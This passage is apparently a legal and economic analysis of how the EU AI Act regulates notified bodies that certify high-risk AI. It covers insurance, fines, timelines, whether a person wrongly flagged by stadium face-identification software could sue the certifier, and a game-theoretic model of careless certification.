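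The answer is clearer if the sister company carries out part of the assessment, as TÜV Rheinland France did at PIP. Under Article 33, a subcontractor or subsidiary must itself meet the requirements of Article 31, including the ban on consultancy. The notified body must tell the notifying authority about the arrangement and take "full responsibility" for the work.

### The provider still pays

Under these rules, the provider still chooses and pays its notified body, as PIP did. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

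Defenders of the arrangement can argue that if public authorities assessed every system, they would need many more specialists, and taxpayers would bear a cost that now falls on the company seeking to sell. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national authorities for the tasks they already have. Defenders also rely on supervision. Jacobs and colleagues write that accreditation, in which a public body checks certifiers against common standards, ensures competence, impartiality and consistency. They work for one of the bodies that do this checking. "Ensures" is too strong, since TÜV Rheinland was a designated and supervised certifier throughout the PIP years.

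The Omnibus introduced a different arrangement for a small group of systems. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, is now responsible for outside assessment of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and of systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body does it badly.

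That is an improvement despite the direct payment, because the certifier's next assignment depends on the Commission rather than on the company it assesses. This suggests that the provider's freedom to choose its assessor does more harm than the fee. But the rule will apply to few systems, mainly some biometric ones, because it covers only systems that already need outside assessment and excludes most AI in regulated products.

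### "Appropriate" insurance

Article 31(9) requires notified bodies to take out "appropriate liability insurance" for their assessment work, unless the member state assumes liability under national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. The paragraph sets no minimum sum. It also does not specify whose losses the policy must cover, so it leaves open whether insurance against claims by the provider alone would be enough.

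Apart from the word "appropriate", this rule is close to the insurance rule in the 1993 Directive, which the Court of Justice had found insufficient to support a right to damages. The Commission repeated it in 2021, four years after that ruling, and the Omnibus did not change it.

The 2017 Medical Devices Regulation is more specific. It requires the scope and value of a notified body's insurance to match the level and geographic reach of its activities and the risk profile of the devices it certifies. The policy must also cover cases in which the body has to suspend, restrict or withdraw certificates. Geographic reach matters because many of the women who won damages from TÜV lived outside the EU. Even this Regulation sets no minimum sum and does not specify which victims the policy must cover, but supervisors can use its criteria to assess a policy.

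In the PIP litigation, paying €3,000 to each of the 13,456 women in the Aix case would come to about €40 million before any final assessment of damages. Insurers have no comparable claims history for pricing an AI certifier's policy, and the Act does not specify what cover the notifying authority should accept.

Under the Omnibus, bodies already notified under product laws may assess AI in products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that an authority has checked their compliance with four paragraphs of Article 31. These cover independence, outside activities, professional integrity and expertise. The check does not have to cover the impartiality procedures in paragraph 6 or the insurance requirement in paragraph 9. Such bodies normally need insurance under their own product law, but nobody has to check beforehand whether the policy covers mistakes about AI.

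### Supervision and fines

A notifying authority with sufficient reason to think a body is failing in its duties must investigate without delay. Under Article 36 it can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It must also assess the certificates the body has issued and make the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have granted.

Other certificates can remain valid for nine months after a notified body's designation is withdrawn if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. This protects providers who did nothing wrong, but it also lets systems checked by the discredited body stay on sale while the other body reassesses them.

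Article 37 is a safeguard against national authorities that are too lenient with local notified bodies. The Commission can investigate and ask the member state to act. If the state does not, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the body's designation itself. The 2021 proposal would have allowed the Commission only to investigate and make the request.

The Act also provides for fines. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, a law firm's online copy of the penalty rules, gives a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaches by operators or notified bodies. The higher figure applies to large companies, so a certification group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and the Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. A certifier with a turnover of €20 million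 could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

Notified bodies can be fined for breaching Article 31, most of Article 33, or Article 34, so a conflict of interest or a lack of insurance can lead to a fine. A careless assessment is less certain to count as a breach. Article 34 requires the body to verify conformity by the prescribed procedure, and a body that followed every step but missed an obvious defect could argue that it had complied.

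The 2021 proposal had no fine specifically for notified bodies that breached their own duties. Its general penalty covered AI systems that did not comply. A separate penalty covered giving false or misleading information to notified bodies or national authorities, so a notified body risked that fine only if it misled an authority.

### When the rules apply

The rules on notified bodies and penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, but notified bodies have had little to certify. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027, and for those in products to 2 August 2028. Article 43 was not postponed and formally applies already, but it has no practical effect yet because the provisions that classify a system as high-risk were postponed too.

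The designation of certifiers is also behind schedule. The Omnibus cites the late creation of national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for the delay. It also introduced the list of codes that authorities use to define which kinds of AI a body may assess, and this list has been in force only since 27 July 2026. Bodies notified under product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus's preamble describes their interim power to assess AI as lasting 18 months, which would end it six months before the requirements for AI in products begin, but the article itself sets only the deadline for applying.

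Many early systems may never go to a certifier. The Act does not apply to the operators of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers further units of the same model. If the stadium company launches its software in November 2027 and does not change the design, it can keep selling the software without a certificate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

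## Whether a person harmed by certified AI could sue the certifier

Suppose the stadium company gets its certificate and sells its face-identification software to a football club. At a match, the software mistakes a supporter for someone on the club's list of banned spectators. Guards hold her for two hours, a video of it spreads online, and she loses her job. It later turns out that the software misidentifies women far more often than the stadium company claimed in its documents, and that the notified body never checked the figure. By then the stadium company is insolvent, so the supporter considers suing the notified body.

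### Which law applies

As Langenbucher points out in *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), the AI Act itself gives a person harmed by certified AI no right to damages. In *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice refused to infer such a right from a law's protective purpose or from a mere duty to carry insurance. In *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems*, a legal and economic study of the Commission's 2021 draft, Winau, Kaiser and colleagues argue that this principle also applies to the AI Act, because the Court took it from earlier case law and stated it in general terms. They find the scholarly criticism of *Schmitt* convincing, but national courts have to follow the ruling.

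Her claim therefore depends on national law. The Rome II Regulation, which sets the EU's rules on which country's law governs non-contractual claims, generally applies the law of the country where the damage occurred. A German notified body could therefore be liable under French law for a wrong match in Lyon and under German law for one in Cologne. It cannot avoid this with a choice-of-law clause, because it has no contract with the people scanned.

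Rome II does not cover violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. In those cases, each country's courts use their own rules to choose the law. The supporter's claim for her detention probably falls within Rome II, but her claim for damage to her reputation may not.

### What she would have to prove

Under German law, she could not rely on the notified body's contract with the stadium company. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected that argument from PIP patients in 2020, and Winau and colleagues think its reasons apply equally to AI. People who walk past a camera do not see the notified body's work, and usually cannot even see the CE marking.

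Her better route is to argue that the AI Act's rules on certification are a protective law. *Schmitt* does not settle this, because it concerned the end users of medical devices, and here the user is the club. Winau and colleagues consider the protective purpose almost evident, because the draft's preamble named health, safety and fundamental rights and mentioned immaterial as well as material harm. One step is also easier than it was in 2020, when the German judges had to reach TÜV's duties through a national statute that referred to the Directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly.

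In France, a person harmed by certified AI would need to prove only fault, damage and a causal link. Winau and colleagues consider this much clearer and easier for victims. French law also compensates purely financial loss.

Under either law she must show that the notified body was careless, which is difficult because the AI Act's requirements are vague. The 2021 draft required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", but the final text requires freedom from errors and completeness only "to the best extent possible". A notified body has to work out what such words mean for each use, and Winau and colleagues expect it to keep wide discretion even once standards exist. Langenbucher adds that experts still disagree about what terms such as "fairness" mean. French judges could blame auditors for overlooking that PIP had ordered no approved gel in a year, but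 it is harder to blame an auditor for accepting an error rate that no standard ruled out.

The supporter has a stronger case than that, because the notified body left a specific claim unchecked. But she first has to find this out, and she may have no access to the audit file. The French PIP claimants had the results of a criminal investigation. The notified body can also argue that the AI Act let it examine the trained model only as a last resort.

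Causation is even harder to prove. Even a face-identification system that complies with the law makes some wrong matches. Suppose a compliant version would have misidentified 10 spectators in a season, and the defective version misidentified those 10 and another 20. The defect harmed 20 of the 30, but it may be impossible to tell from the software which 20. A court that requires proof for the individual claimant, as the Frankenthal court did with Schmitt's implants, might reject all 30 claims.

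Since the notified body examined the software, the provider may also have updated it, or the club may have lowered the similarity score that counts as a match. The supporter would need to know which version and settings produced her match, and whether the flaw was already there when the notified body last had a chance to find it. If the provider hid an update, the notified body could argue, as TÜV did, that its client had deceived it.

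Her harm is not physical either. German law compensates non-financial harm only in limited cases, including deprivation of liberty, so her two hours with the guards may count for more than the humiliation that followed. French courts awarded PIP claimants damages for anxiety alone, which suggests she would have a stronger claim in France.

Even if the injured person wins, the notified body's insurance may not pay. Langenbucher thinks the insurance the AI Act requires is more likely meant to cover claims by the provider.

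If the police had bought the software, the assessor would have been a public authority, and the supporter would have to sue the state. Langenbucher describes this route as demanding under German law. The state pays only if the victim has no other claim, for instance against an insurer, and courts have often held that an authority's duties serve the general public rather than individuals.

### Strict liability and the directive that the Commission withdrew

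In a strict liability claim against the provider, the person harmed would not have to prove fault. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

It also helps claimants prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that guard against the harm in question. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the defendant must then rebut it.

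These rules do not cover notified bodies. The businesses that can be liable include manufacturers, importers and manufacturers' authorised representatives, and in some cases distributors, fulfilment services and online platforms. The new Directive also covers providers of "related services", but it defines these as digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. An audit does not fit that definition. Langenbucher also concludes that certifiers remain outside the Directive. Like its predecessor, the Directive leaves fault-based claims under national law intact.

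The supporter might not gain much from the Directive even against a solvent provider. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, and the financial losses that result from these. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so she would have a claim if the incident left her with a diagnosed disorder. Otherwise she would have to rely on national fault rules or on data protection law, perhaps against the club. The Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where the liable businesses are insolvent.

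The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have suited the harmed person's case better. Hacker (2023) explains in *The European AI Liability Directives* that it left claims to national fault rules but added duties to disclose evidence, as well as presumptions about fault and causation. The directive could also have covered violations of fundamental rights and purely financial losses. But Hacker called the Commission's approach half-hearted because it relied mainly on disclosure and narrowly defined presumptions.

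It would have applied to claims against the stadium company and the club but, according to Langenbucher, not to claims against certifiers. It might have helped with those indirectly, because notified bodies send their audit reports to the provider, and an order for the provider to disclose its documents could have revealed what the auditors had missed.

The Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*.

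### The asymmetry argument and the objections to it

Winau and colleagues defend letting victims sue mainly with an argument about incentives that the Bundesgerichtshof used in 2020. A notified body that is liable only to its client will tend to approve when it is unsure, because a wrongful refusal can make it liable even for the profits the provider lost through a late launch. The argument is stronger for AI because vague requirements produce more doubtful cases.

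The asymmetry is not complete, because a provider that has had to compensate victims may be able to recover some of the money from the notified body, a possibility Langenbucher mentions. A lax certificate can then cost the notified body money even if victims have no claim against it. But this check works only if the provider is solvent and did not cause the problem by fraud, so it would not have worked in the PIP case.

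German scholars had already debated certifiers' liability for medical devices, and Winau and colleagues discuss how the objections raised in that debate apply to AI. One objection is that the provider is already liable to everyone its product harms, so a second defendant is unnecessary. They reply that the certifier's liability is narrower, because it requires fault. The supporter's case suggests another answer, since the provider's strict liability does not cover most of her harm.

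Two of the scholars, Beyerbach and Brüggemeier, rejected liability because the risk to the certifier would have no clear limit. In a 1931 case about careless accountants, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo likewise feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Certifying face identification seems to carry that risk, because a camera at a stadium gate scans everyone who enters.

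Winau and colleagues reply that the draft allowed such systems in public spaces only in exceptional cases. This is unconvincing because the restriction applies to live identification for law enforcement, not to a private football club. A better answer is that being scanned does not give anyone a claim. Only people who suffered harm and can prove both carelessness and causation could recover, and the problems of proof already keep that group small. Manufacturers face an equally open class of claimants without the protection of a fault requirement.

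Nietsch and Osmanovic, who also defended the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Schmitt*, criticised using damages claims to control a conflict of interest that arises from handing assessment to private companies. They have a point. If the problem is that providers choose their own assessor, taking that choice away would be more direct. But Winau and colleagues argue that private claims are worth considering as an additional check because public authorities have limited resources.

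### Why price competition favours careless certifiers

Winau and colleagues also built a game-theoretic model of how providers and notified bodies respond to each other. In the model, some providers comply with the law out of conviction, and the others only if it pays. Some notified bodies check systems properly, while others take the fee and issue a "courtesy certificate" without a real check. Providers and users cannot tell the two kinds of body apart.

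Let α be the share of providers that comply out of conviction and β the share of notified bodies that check properly. If only those providers comply, a user can expect a certified system to be compliant with probability β + (1 − β)α. Without certification the probability would be α, so the certificate adds β(1 − α). If α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the certificate raises the user's confidence from 80 to 90 per cent. If no body checks properly, the certificate adds nothing.

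A single certifier could set its fee so high that only compliant providers would find a certificate worth buying, and users could then trust every certificate. Competition between certifiers prevents this by pushing the fee down to the cost of the work. Careless certifiers have lower costs because they skip the work, so they undercut the careful ones and drive them out of the market. Users can then no longer rely on a certificate to tell whether a provider is compliant.

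This result depends on an unstated assumption in the model. In the profit formula, a careful body values acting on its sense of duty at least as much as a proper check costs, so it should be willing to work for a low fee. It goes out of business only if its fees must cover expenses such as staff wages, which is a realistic enough assumption.

The model also leaves out reputation. Langenbucher explains that reputation restrains certifiers only if outsiders can observe their failures, and that a new firm with no reputation to lose may profit from leniency.

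Damages and fines change the calculation. A body that issues a courtesy certificate then faces an expected cost of

(1 − α)(h + s)ϑ

- α is again the share of providers that comply, so 1 − α is the chance that the certified system does not comply.
- h is the amount the body has to pay to harmed third parties.
- s is the fine.
- ϑ is the probability that someone reports the false certificate and the sanctions follow.

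Suppose α is 0.8, h and s total €1.5 million, and ϑ is 0.1. The expected cost of each courtesy certificate is then (1 − 0.8) × €1.5 million × 0.1, or €30,000.

Ignoring other costs and any sense of duty, the expected sanction deters carelessness only if it exceeds the money a body saves by skipping the check. If a proper check costs €40,000 and the fee is €60,000, a careful body earns €20,000 per certificate. A careless one earns €30,000 on average, after subtracting the expected sanction of €30,000 from the fee, so carelessness is still more profitable. Raising the probability of sanctions from 10 to 14 per cent would change this, because the expected sanction would rise to €42,000, more than the €40,000 saved.

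Winau and colleagues compare the expected sanction with the certification fee to determine whether a careless notified body can stay in business. At a fee of €60,000 it can, because the expected sanction is €30,000, only half the fee. At a fee of €25,000 it would lose €5,000 on each certificate, but a careful body could not survive on that fee either.

When notified bodies compete on price, the cost saved by being careless is the more important threshold. If the expected sanction is €30,000, careless bodies can cut their fee to €30,000, while careful ones need €40,000. If the sanction rises to €42,000, careless bodies lose money at the €40,000 fee that careful ones can still charge.

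In practice h may be small. In the model, victims always claim and authorities always impose the fine once someone has reported a false certificate, but the supporter's difficulties with proof suggest that many victims would recover nothing. If insurance covers the successful claims, the incentive weakens further unless the insurer charges careless bodies more.

Winau and colleagues conclude that damages work better than fines if people can tell that a certified system in use does not comply, because damages give each of them a reason to report it. If people cannot tell, fines are more efficient, and the money can help fund the authorities that look for violations. Face identification mostly falls into the second case. The supporter knows that the software was wrong about her, but not whether its error rate was unlawful. The final AI Act added fines for notified bodies, though these may not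 cover a careless assessment.

### Certifiers as gatekeepers

More recent work, such as the Tilburg University article *The gatekeeping role of notified bodies in the AI Act* (2025), describes notified bodies as gatekeepers. The term comes from financial regulation, where it refers to private firms, such as auditors, that can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Sierra (2026) asks in a conference paper why EU rule-makers chose to rely on notified bodies despite their weak accountability.

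Some scholars of financial markets want gatekeepers such as auditors to be strictly liable to third parties, often up to a cap. Courts would then not have to decide how much care an auditor should have taken. Critics reply that gatekeepers that cannot tell honest clients from fraudulent ones will charge all of them for the risk, which may drive honest clients away.

Langenbucher argues against extending strict liability to AI certifiers. Because the legal standards are unsettled, the outcome of a lawsuit is hard to predict and liability insurance is expensive. Fear of liability may lead certifiers to demand more than the law requires. The public is also likely to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, although the certifier may have examined only a narrow question with limited access to the model. Strict liability would then fall on a firm that was often not best placed to prevent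 the harm.

These are good reasons against strict liability, but they are weaker against the supporter's claim, which requires fault. A court can take unclear standards into account when it decides whether the notified body was careless. A body with limited access to the model would be liable only for missing problems it should have noticed with that access.

Langenbucher would rather rely on independence rules like those for notified bodies and on a channel inside the client company, similar to an audit committee, through which the certifier and management would deal with each other. She also wants certifiers to publish their testing methods and standards, but to report each client's result only as a short certificate or score. She accepts that certifiers might lose a commercial advantage if competitors could copy their methods. Published methods would also help the supporter, because a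 court could compare the tests the notified body promised with those it ran on the stadium company's software.
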